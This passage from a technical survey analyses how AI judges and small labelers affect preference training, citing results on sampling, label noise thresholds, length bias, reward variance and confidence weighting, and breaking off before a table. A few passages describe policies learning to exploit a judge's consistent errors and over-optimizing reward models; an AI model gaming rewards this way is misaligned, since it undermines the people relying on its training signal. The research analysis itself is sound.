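The judge averaged 67.9 across four benchmarks with one sample, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Using a second model, trained to recognize bad judgments, to discard the worse half before adding up the rest raised the 32-sample score to 72.8. On RewardBench, adding up all 32 samples brought the 27B judge about level with a 671B-parameter judge given one sample.

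That comparison is less favorable to the small judge than it looks. The starting figure of 67.9 comes from a randomly sampled judgment. When the judge always chose its most probable next word, a single judgment scored 69.9, so using 32 samples added only 1.1 points. The 671B model also uses only a small part of its parameters for each word it generates, so 32 judgments from the 27B model probably took more computation than one from the larger model. Sampling still saves memory and avoids the need to train a larger judge.

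Repeated judgments stop helping because voting moves the label toward the answer the judge usually gives. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on a certain pair and its attempts are independent. The majority of three attempts is then right with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. On a pair where the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones, which are the errors a policy can learn to exploit.

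The results fit this explanation. On PPE Correctness, a test with answer keys, 32 samples improved the judge only from 59.8% to 60.4%, and discarding bad judgments raised it to 63.2%. An ordinary reward model built from the same 27B Gemma model, with comparable training data, reached 66.7% in a single pass. The training method also affects how much a judge gains from extra samples. A more conventional judge, also built from the same Gemma model with comparable training data, gained 0.6 points from eight samples, while DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.7. For PaLM 2, averaging explanations had made the labels worse.

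Reasoning changes a label's confidence as well as its accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that their labelers gave fairly reliable probabilities when answering immediately. When labelers reasoned in writing first, they usually settled on one response and gave it a probability close to 1, even on doubtful pairs. The researchers clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained policy less extreme. A reward model that learns from probabilities can lose some of the benefit of more accurate labels if every probability is close to 0 or 1.

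### Judging a problem one cannot solve

Two solutions to a math problem may both be fluent and well laid out, but one ends in 12 and the other in 15. A judge that can solve the problem only has to check which solution matches its own answer. Otherwise it must find the faulty step, and if it can't do that either, it has little to go on except length, tone and formatting. Wang and colleagues saw their reward models favoring longer answers early in training. The models were right on 82% of pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and on 57% of pairs where people had preferred the shorter one.

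JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues published in 2024, tests judges on pairs of this kind, with responses to difficult questions from four fields. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the scores of several judges, including OpenAI's o3-mini at three settings for how long it reasons.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
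| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Skywork reward model, 0.6B | 62.3% | 66.3% | 82.1% | 59.5% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B (Llama) | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model in 2024, did no better than chance on knowledge and barely better on reasoning. These models are old, and the coding scores rest on few pairs (they move in steps of about 2.4 points, which fits a set of 42), but the differences between fields are informative. With the same parameters and more time to reason, o3-mini gained about 20 points on reasoning, 17 on coding and less than 5 on knowledge. Extra time can help a judge work out a proof, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. The 8B reward model was ahead of o3-mini on knowledge and well behind on reasoning and coding.

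Longer reasoning is also less useful when a question has no answer to work out. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, averaged 78.8% on JudgeBench, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o. But when Liu and colleagues tested it on 300 examples from RewardBench, which also covers chat and safety, it did worse than a 236B-parameter judge that didn't reason at such length. They concluded that long reasoning doesn't much improve judgment in general.

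A correct reference answer spares the judge the hardest part of its job, which is solving the problem. The judge only has to see which response agrees with the reference, and a small model can often do that. A weak judge therefore has more to gain from a reference than a strong one, which could have found the answer anyway. A wrong reference would do corresponding damage, because the judge would confidently favor the wrong response. For many math and coding tasks, developers use a program instead of a judge to compare final answers or run tests. References are most useful for questions with a known answer that a response can express in many ways.

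In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues gave judges guidance instead of answers. They had GPT-4o write evaluation principles for each pair and kept only those that led to the correct verdict. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, these principles raised the accuracy of an untrained 27B Gemma judge from 59.1% to 68.0%, and GPT-4o's own accuracy from 76.1% to 77.8%. The weaker judge gained about five times as much but remained less accurate. Selecting the principles required the correct labels, so this method can't be used to label new pairs. But the result suggests that a good part of the smaller judge's errors came from lacking the right criteria.

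Telling a judge which response is better differs from giving it the correct answer to the task. When preparing training examples, Liu and colleagues sometimes told the judge the better response and asked it to write the evaluation. The judge then sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks.

People benefit similarly from outside help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points. The improvement was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what to look for, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which added search engines, other language models and a way to run code.

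These results matter for supervising more capable models. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI supervision might work for powerful systems if the supervisor's capability grew in proportion to the system's. A labeler with a reference answer, a program test or a search engine can be less capable than the policy and still label correctly. This only works where someone can supply the answer or the test, which may not be possible for the hardest tasks of a very capable policy.

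### Easy pairs and hard pairs

A labeler's accuracy varies with the pairs it labels, even when its size, training and computation are fixed. Lin and colleagues took the pairs of Reddit summaries that Lee and colleagues had used and sorted them by how confident the human annotators had been. They had Llama 3.3 70B label 500 pairs sampled from each of four confidence levels. Its accuracy fell as the annotators' confidence fell, and so did the accuracy of an 8B reward model trained on AI labels.

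Size matters most on pairs where the worse response looks better. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks in the Skywork comparison, calls these pairs hard, and calls pairs easy when the better response also looks better. Between the 0.6B and 8B Skywork models built on Qwen3, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.1% on hard pairs but only from 90.3% to 91.9% on easy ones.

Training data mattered even more on these pairs. The best older 70B model was right on 92.1% of the easy pairs and 54.0% of the hard ones, about the same as the 0.6B model. The 8B Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 was right on 86.5% of the hard pairs.

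A developer can use this by choosing which pairs to label, or by producing pairs that need no labeler. Lin and colleagues prompted a model for a deliberately good response and a deliberately bad one, and took the intended order as the label. They also paired each kind with ordinary responses, and used GPT-4o to check how often the intended order was wrong. On helpfulness, GPT-4o rated the ordinary response above the deliberately good one in 15.4% of pairs from a 2B model and 3.4% of pairs from a 32B model. Labeling was easier with the larger policy because it was better at writing good or bad responses when prompted to.

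A reward model learns less from pairs that are easy to label. An 8B reward model trained only on pairs with a deliberately good and a deliberately bad response was 65% accurate on harmlessness and 78% on summarization. The same model reached 71% and 82% when trained on ordinary pairs, with noisier labels from the 70B labeler. On helpfulness, the two versions were within a point of each other.

A labeler's accuracy can also fall as the policy it trains improves. When both of the policy's responses are good, the difference between them is small and may lie in a detail that the labeler can't check. A labeler that scored 80% on an early version of the policy could do much worse on a later one, so a developer who relies on a weaker labeler has to keep measuring its accuracy on the policy's current responses.

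## How much label accuracy a policy needs to improve

The case for a larger labeler also depends on more accurate labels producing better policies. Even if that were always true, a developer would still need to know how much accuracy is enough. If a labeler's errors are random, a short calculation shows that it only has to be right slightly more than half the time for the policy to improve. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels mostly support this. Systematic errors are more dangerous, and an accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them from random ones.

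### The gain from an imperfect labeler

Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and their true qualities differ by $\Delta$. The labeler picks the better one with probability $p$, however large or small the gap. A random pick has, on average, the midpoint of the two qualities. The better response is $\Delta/2$ above that midpoint and the worse one $\Delta/2$ below it, so the labeler's choice beats a random pick on average by

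$$p\,\frac{\Delta}{2} - (1-p)\,\frac{\Delta}{2} = (2p-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

Over many pairs, the gain is $(2p-1)$ times half the mean gap. It is positive whenever $p$ is above one half, and it doesn't depend on the labeler's size or on what the labeler could write itself.

A labeler with accuracy $p$ achieves a fraction $2p-1$ of a perfect labeler's gain. This fraction is 0.56 for PaLM 2 L, which was right on 78.0% of summary pairs, and 0.254 for PaLM 2 XS, which was right on 62.7%. If the two summaries in a pair differ by 10 points on average, a perfect labeler's choices are 5 points better than random ones, PaLM 2 L's are 2.8 points better, and PaLM 2 XS's are about 1.3 points better.

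More labels can make up for the weaker signal because random errors partly cancel. Over $n$ labels, the signal grows in proportion to $n$, but the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. XS therefore needs about $(0.56/0.254)^2 \approx 4.9$ times as many labels as L to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. This assumes that every label adds the same amount of noise, which is reasonable if most of the noise comes from differences between pairs. If the labelers' own errors are the only noise, XS needs about 6.6 times as many labels.

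By the lower estimate, the 92,000 pairs that XS labeled for Lee and colleagues were worth about 19,000 labeled by L. If 19,000 good labels are enough to learn what makes a summary good, it isn't surprising that the two policies performed almost equally well.

A reward model trained on such labels can also learn the right order. For a given pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the better response scores $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ above the worse one. This gap is smaller with XS's labels (0.52 points) than with L's (1.27 points), but it still favors the better response.

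Real labelers are usually more accurate when the quality gap between two responses is large, which makes their labels more useful. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 4 and half have a gap of 1, and a labeler is right on 70% of pairs overall. If it is right on 90% of the large gaps and 50% of the small ones, its choices beat random ones by 0.8 on average. If those two accuracies are reversed, the gain is only 0.2, a quarter as much, even though overall accuracy is still 70%.

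### Training on corrupted labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how much random label error a policy can tolerate. They trained an 11B reward model on human preferences and treated its labels as correct. A 770M policy wrote pairs of responses, the reward model labeled them, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels before training the policy with DPO. The same 11B model then judged the trained policy against the SFT baseline on summarization and dialogue.

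With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy still won more than half of the comparisons. Raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

The signal-to-noise calculation suggests why. Training with a labeler of accuracy $p$ takes $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many labels as training with a perfect one, which is about 3 times as many at 20% error, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A fixed dataset can be large enough for the smaller increases, but it soon becomes too small as the error rate rises. PaLM 2 XS, with an error rate of about 37%, was close to the range where the number of labels needed rises steeply, and PaLM 2 L, at 22%, was well below it.

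At 50% error, the win rate fell below one half. Random labels can make the policy worse because training still changes it, but the labels give no information about which changes are improvements.

For judges that mark single answers right or wrong, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a threshold. They studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Their measure of a judge is

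$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR},$$

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the judge is right with probability $p$ on both kinds of answer, $J = p - (1-p) = 2p-1$, the same factor as before.

In the simplest version of their model, the probability $b$ that the policy gives a wrong answer changes during training at the rate

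$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides them. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether errors become rarer or more common, and its size affects only how fast this happens. The title refers to the prediction that a noisy judge slows learning without changing where it ends.

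Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3B model on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts at fixed rates and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
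| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The threshold appeared where the theory predicted, and training with a judge only slightly worse than chance made the policy collapse. The length limit on answers may explain some of that collapse, because the training software gave a reward of zero to any answer that exceeded it, and weaker policies may write longer answers.

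The claim that noise affects only speed has less support. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the policies trained with noisier judges were still well behind. Rad and colleagues leave open whether those policies would have caught up.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ show that the kind of error matters too. On tasks that a policy usually fails, a strict judge is safer than a lenient one. When a policy solves 13% of problems, a judge that accepts all the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones gives about five out of six rewards to wrong answers. If the judge instead rejects 70% of the correct answers and all the wrong ones, it gives few rewards, all for correct answers. The equation gives the same ranking, since rare rewards make $\sigma(b)$ smaller and speed up learning early in training.

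Plain accuracy can be misleading when a judge scores single answers. If 90% of a policy's answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its $J$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

Larger policies also tolerate some noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an 8B Qwen3 model trained with 5% to 20% reward noise finished within 1 point of the 89.0% it scored with clean rewards. It lost 1.4 points at 25% noise and 2.0 points at 30%. These experiments used tasks with clear right answers, and the researchers corrupted rewards at random, whereas a language model's mistakes are rarely random.

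### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose a labeler always prefers the longer response. Suppose also that summaries get better as they lengthen to 40 words, because they cover more of the post, and get worse beyond that, because they ramble. While the policy writes summaries of 20 to 40 words, the labeler is right every time. Training on its labels makes the summaries longer. Once they run from 40 to 60 words, the same rule is wrong every time.

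A million more labels would not help, because they would only reinforce the reward model's bias toward longer responses. The $(2p-1)$ formula still holds for each batch of pairs, but the label accuracy $p$ now depends on what the policy writes, and it falls during training.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how strongly a labeler's preferences can shape a policy. They used the online form of DPO, with PaLM 2 as the labeler. When they told the labeler to prefer responses that were "helpful and very short", the average length of the policy's responses fell from about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 40. Human ratings of quality fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the SFT baseline's 3.19. This preference was deliberate, but the policy would learn an unintended one in the same way.

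Human labels can have this problem as well. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13B policy on each of 14 preference datasets. Two of them consisted of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots' answers. The policy's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 after training on about 20,000 votes from 2023, and to 58.1 after training instead on about 34,000 from 2024. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. Training on the 2024 votes also lowered the policy's average over all tests, from 56.8 to 51.5.

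Confidence filtering can remove some errors. Gao and colleagues also simulated labelers that err mostly on close pairs, and found that discarding the least certain labels improved the policy even when it removed more than half of the data. However, they measured certainty with the same model that defined the correct labels, which no developer could do in practice. Filtering did not help when errors were spread evenly over all pairs. It would presumably also fail with the labeler that favors longer responses, because that labeler is most confident when one response is much longer.

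A developer who has some trustworthy labels can instead estimate the bias and correct for it. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), policies trained on a plain mixture of AI and human labels did clearly worse than policies trained on the true labels, and a bias correction closed much of the gap. But in one of the experiments, a 1.7B model replaced the human annotators and also judged the results, so the correction still needs to be tested against people's real preferences. For summarization, the paper used a 30B model as its low-quality labeler and described a 20B model as more capable, so parameter count was again a poor guide to labeler quality.

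### Replacing one labeler with another

Guo and colleagues also varied the labeler's size while training the same PaLM 2 XS policy to summarize Reddit posts. The table lists the trained policies' win rates, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, next to the labeling accuracies that Lee and colleagues measured. The last column compares each policy with one trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences.

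| Labeler | Labeling accuracy | Win rate over SFT baseline | Win rate over human-feedback policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 82.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 86.9% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 95.2% | 87.5% |

The same-size labeler was good enough to match human feedback, but the larger ones were clearly better. Their advantage was much bigger than the 3-point difference Lee and colleagues found between L and XS. Human raters also scored the policy trained with L higher, giving it an average quality of 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the policy trained with XS.

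The reward model is one likely reason for the difference. Lee and colleagues trained one on the labels, while Guo and colleagues' policy learned from the labeler directly. When Guo and colleagues used a reward model trained on L's labels in their own procedure, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained directly on L's feedback. A reward model that reproduces L's judgments this poorly also loses much of L's advantage over XS. The labeler's size may therefore matter more when it judges the policy's responses throughout training.

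Labeler accuracy predicts the order of the three policies' win rates but not the gaps between them. From XS to S, accuracy rose by 11 points and the win rate over the baseline by less than 5. From S to L, accuracy rose by 4 points and the win rate by 8. Accuracy was measured on a fixed set of summaries by other models, and L may have lost less accuracy than the smaller labelers as the XS policy's summaries improved.

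Guo and colleagues then used XS to label for a larger policy, PaLM 2 S, on helpful dialogue. The trained policy beat its SFT baseline 77.4% of the time, compared with 92.2% when L was the labeler. A labeler smaller than the policy still helped, as the $(2p-1)$ calculation allows, but considerably less than L did. This suggests that weaker models can train more capable ones in the right direction, but may limit how much they improve.

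Among large labelers, the choice seems to matter less. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared five labelers by having each judge responses to the same 10,000 prompts, then training a policy with DPO on each set of labels. The policies' averages over twelve benchmarks were 57.3 with GPT-4o, 57.2 with the 405B Llama 3.1, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with the 70B Llama 3.1.

The 0.7-point spread between labelers could be a fair share of the gain from preference training, which moves these benchmarks only slightly. In a separate test with an early version of the model, the best DPO setting raised the average from 55.7 to 57.3. None of the five labelers was weak by 2024 standards, so the comparison provides little evidence about labelers near the threshold.

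Ivison and colleagues varied the reward model instead, training a 13B policy with each of four reward models. They scored the reward models on RewardBench and also used them for best-of-N selection, which samples several responses from the SFT baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. The last two columns give the trained policies' accuracy on grade-school math and their average over all tests.

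| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-N | Policy, math | Policy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, one dataset | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, one dataset | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

With the single dataset, the larger reward model raised the policy's math score by 5 points but its average score by only 0.6. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score. The larger reward models helped far more with selecting responses than with training the policy.

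### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model gives three responses scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the responses correctly, so they are equally good for best-of-N selection, which picks the top response. In reinforcement learning, the second would barely change the policy because its scores are so close together.

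*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses that the policy itself writes:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses the policy samples for the same prompt. The researchers proved that as this variance falls, the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. This holds for any accuracy, so a policy can take arbitrarily long to improve even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

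Their main experiment trained a 2.8B policy with several reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model as the gold judge. One reward model ranked every pair as the gold judge did, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models were right on only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630. The perfectly accurate model improved true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the gold judge's own scores.

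After one pass, the rise in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative sign is largely due to the deliberately squeezed model, and with so few reward models neither figure is precise. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because true quality stopped rising earlier with the imperfect reward models and could then fall (over-optimization).

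Accuracy figures are even less reliable because they depend on the choice of test pairs. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was right on 76.2% of pairs from those models but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The reward model trained entirely on the policy's responses was right on 63.0% of pairs from other models and 66.0% of pairs from the policy. A standard benchmark would favor the first reward model, even though training with it produced a worse policy.

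Reward variance matters less for DPO, which uses only the labeler's choice. When training uses the scores themselves, the best reward model depends on the policy. The researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all the policies. Training with the highest-variance model raised that model's scores the most for every policy, but the model was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. A reward model that works well for one policy may give nearly equal scores to everything a more capable policy writes, and the more capable policy would learn slowly even if every ranking were correct.

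## Labelers smaller than the policy

If a labeler only has to be right somewhat more often than wrong, it could be far smaller than the policy. Tao and Li tested this by training policies of up to 13 billion parameters on labels from OPT-125M, which has 125 million. These policies performed about as well as policies trained on human labels. But the labeler had first been trained on tens of thousands of human choices, and it never judged anything the policies wrote.

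### Teaching a 125M model to label

The experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowd workers chose the better of two replies in a conversation. Tao and Li split 100,000 of these pairs into two parts and kept the human choices in only one. They used that part to fine-tune OPT-125M on the preferred replies and then train it with DPO. The trained model then labeled the other part.

The labeler rated each reply by the score that DPO implies, $\beta \log\big(\pi_w(y\mid x)/\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_w$ is the labeler after DPO and $\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same model just before it. A reply gets a high score if preference training made it more probable. If DPO doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of the other, their scores with $\beta = 0.1$ are about 0.07 and −0.07. The labeler then picks the first reply, even if the second is still more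 probable.

The researchers then fine-tuned a policy on the replies the labeler picked and trained it with DPO on the labels. They trained a second policy of the same size on the human labels for the same pairs. A reward model built on Mistral-7B served as the gold judge and scored both policies' replies to new prompts. The table gives the two policies' average scores and includes results with two other small labelers.

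| Source of the labels | OPT-1.3B policy | Mistral-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |

OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 before any tuning, so human labels and the small labeler's labels both helped a great deal. The small labeler also did about as well as human labelers for larger policies and for Reddit summaries. It did nearly as well when only a sixteenth of the data, about 6,000 pairs, had human labels.

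Tao and Li say that a weak labeler can match or exceed human labels, but their evidence supports matching more strongly than exceeding. When they repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits, the average was 4.81 with the weak labeler and 4.67 with human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. A variance of 0.12 means that individual runs typically differ from the average by about 0.35, so a lead of 0.14 could easily be chance. In GPT-4's comparisons of the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts, each won about half the time.

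### A small labeler is not an untrained one

Tao and Li also trained one policy, OPT-1.3B, on labels from four models. They trained OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B on the human choices, as before, but prompted GPT-4 without training it, using the instructions from Lee and colleagues' PaLM 2 experiment. The three trained labelers led to policies of nearly equal quality, and OPT-125M's labels led to a better policy than GPT-4's did.

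The near-tie between the trained labelers is good evidence that size mattered little on this task, since Llama-3-8B has 64 times as many parameters as OPT-125M. GPT-4's result is evidence about the effect of training. Preferences between chatty replies are partly a matter of taste, and OPT-125M was trained on thousands of these workers' choices, while GPT-4 was given only a general description. Separating the effects of size and training would require training GPT-4 on the same choices.

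*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* builds on this method and includes measurements of how much each factor contributes to labeling accuracy. Moving from a 0.5B to a 7B Qwen labeler raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 65.7%. Giving OPT-125M 40% of the human labels instead of 10% raised it from 60.4% to 65.6%. The training method mattered most. When the researchers replaced the DPO score with a single output trained directly on the Bradley-Terry loss, the accuracy of their small labelers rose from 54.9% to 64.8%. (The three comparisons use slightly different test data, but the ranking is clear enough.)

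OPT-125M can replace a large labeler mainly because it learned from human preference labels. In that respect it is closer to InstructGPT's 6B reward model than to PaLM 2 XS, which judged summaries from instructions alone.

### How 60.6% agreement can be enough

OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. If the human labels were all correct and OPT-125M's errors were random, training on its labels would achieve about a fifth of the gain from training on human labels. The actual gain was much larger, which Tao and Li explain by noting that the human labels are noisy too.

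The evidence comes from the pairs on which the labeler and the crowd workers disagreed. The gold judge preferred the labeler's choice on 44.3% of these pairs, and GPT-4 preferred it on 46%. In one pair, about which vegetables have the most health benefits, the labeler preferred a reply that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the crowd worker preferred a reply that only asked what the user meant. GPT-4 was also unsure about many of the disputed pairs. When it judged the same pair ten times, its majority answer came up 84% of the time on average where labeler and worker agreed, and 66% where they disagreed.

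These figures don't show that the labeler judged better than people, because both judges still sided with the crowd workers slightly more often than not. They do suggest that most disagreements were about pairs where the choice hardly mattered. Where labeler and worker agreed, the gold judge scored the chosen reply 2.27 points above the rejected one on average. Where they disagreed, the worker's choice was ahead by only 0.36 points. The average lead of the chosen reply over all pairs is therefore

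$$0.606 \times 2.27 + 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.52$$

for the human labels, and

$$0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.23$$

for the labeler's. By this measure the labeler achieved 81% of what the human labels did. With random errors at the same rate, the average lead would be only about 0.32.

Tao and Li also trained a policy on human labels after reversing 39.4% of them at random. It scored 3.91, compared with 4.84 for the policy trained on OPT-125M's labels. They trained another policy on OPT-125M's labels for only the pairs where it contradicted the crowd workers. That policy scored 4.01, far above the untuned model's 2.2. Some of that gain probably came from the supervised step, since the replies in those pairs averaged more than 5 points.

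Nearly all of this depends on the gold judge, which is a model trained on preference data. If it shares the small labeler's biases, it will score that labeler's policy too highly. Two other reward models gave the same overall result, which makes this problem less likely, but they could share those biases too, and no people rated the policies.

### Weighting each pair by confidence

If a small labeler errs mostly on close pairs, it makes sense to give those pairs less influence. The method in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the labeler's confidence,

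$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the labeler's scores for the reply it picked and the one it rejected. $C$ is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Suppose the labeler scores two replies 2.5 and −0.5. The margin is 3, $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95, and $C$ is about 0.90. If it scores another pair 1.1 and 0.9, the margin is 0.2, $\sigma(0.2)$ is about 0.55, and $C$ is about 0.10. The first pair, on which the labeler is more confident, counts about nine times as much as the second.

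In the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ is the probability $p$ that the labeler picked the better reply, so $C$ equals $2p-1$. Although the paper doesn't mention it, this is the fraction of a perfect labeler's gain that an imperfect one achieves. If the labeler's probabilities are reliable, the method weights each pair by how useful its label is.

The researchers first tried a cruder method, discarding the pairs on which the labeler was least confident, before arriving at this weighting. The labeler's own confidence was enough here, unlike in Gao and colleagues' filtering experiment. The table shows the share of prompts on which a gold judge scored the policy's reply above the SFT baseline's, averaged over the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the helpful part and both combined.

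| Training data | OPT-1.3B policy, OPT-125M labeler | Qwen2.5-7B policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B labeler |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| All pairs, labeler's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

Weighting did better still and needs no cutoff. In the main experiments, the labeler learned from 30% of the human labels and labeled the remaining 70% of the pairs for the policy. Averaged over four test sets, the OPT-1.3B policy won 68.8% of comparisons with its baseline, while a policy trained on all the human labels won 66.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 70.6% and 65.1%. With 20% of the human labels, a policy trained this way scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% with all of them.

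A lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence when each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers evaluated their main policies on three separate parts of the test set, and the scores typically varied by 1 to 5 points, not counting any variation between training runs. The human-label baseline for OPT-1.3B on the combined HH-RLHF data also differs between experiments, at 64.4% in the filtering experiment and 71.5% in the main one. Training on the most confident 30% of pairs gave 67.7%, so whether it beat human labels depends on which baseline is used.

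The scoring method could also favor the small labeler. Each policy began with supervised fine-tuning on the replies marked as preferred in its own labels, so policies with different labels had different starting points. The description suggests that each policy was compared with its own starting point. If so, a policy with a worse start would have had an easier opponent.

The advantage over human labels also shrank as the Qwen policies grew. On HH-RLHF it was 9.9 points for a 1.5B policy, 7.3 for 3B, 4.1 for 7B and 1.8 for 14B. The paper attributes such declines to stronger baselines, which leave less room for improvement. A labeler that falls behind as the policy gets larger would produce the same pattern, though the OPT policies show no steady trend.

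Confidence also can't reveal an error that the labeler learned from its training data. In one example, about someone who wanted to get away with not paying taxes, the labeler chose between two useless replies with a confidence of 0.9999. The researchers also tested this by deliberately teaching the labeler to prefer some harmful replies. As the share of such examples rose from 5% to 20%, the policy's score on harmlessness fell from 69.3% to 65.1%, despite the weighting.

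### Pairs the policy didn't write

The main experiments in both studies used pairs that were fixed before training. OPT-125M compared existing replies from HH-RLHF, not replies from the 13B policy that its labels helped train.

In one experiment in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a 3B Qwen policy kept writing new response pairs during training, and a 0.5B labeler judged them. With confidence weighting, the policy beat its SFT baseline on only 55.1% of HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 73.3% in the main results, which used fixed pairs. On Reddit summaries it won 46.2% of the time, so it was worse than the baseline.

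Size can't explain the failure, because a different 0.5B reward model in the same role brought the policy to 85.3% on HH-RLHF and 66.9% on summaries. The researchers attribute the failure to the labeler's training data, which contained only replies from the original dataset, while the policy's new replies looked quite different. Tests on fixed pairs therefore miss some problems that small labelers have in live reinforcement learning, which is a reason to test a small labeler on responses from the more capable model it will supervise.

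### Labels without a judge

A developer who knows which model wrote each response may not need a labeler. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had a 3B and a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model answer the same prompts, and always labeled the 3B model's response as better. They then trained an 8B policy on these pairs with DPO. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between the two responses (the "delta") can improve a policy even when neither response is as good as what the policy already writes.

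The policy was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the SFT baseline of the open model Tülu 3. Its standard preference data came from much stronger sources. Models of up to about 70B parameters wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them, and the judging alone cost roughly $10,000. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

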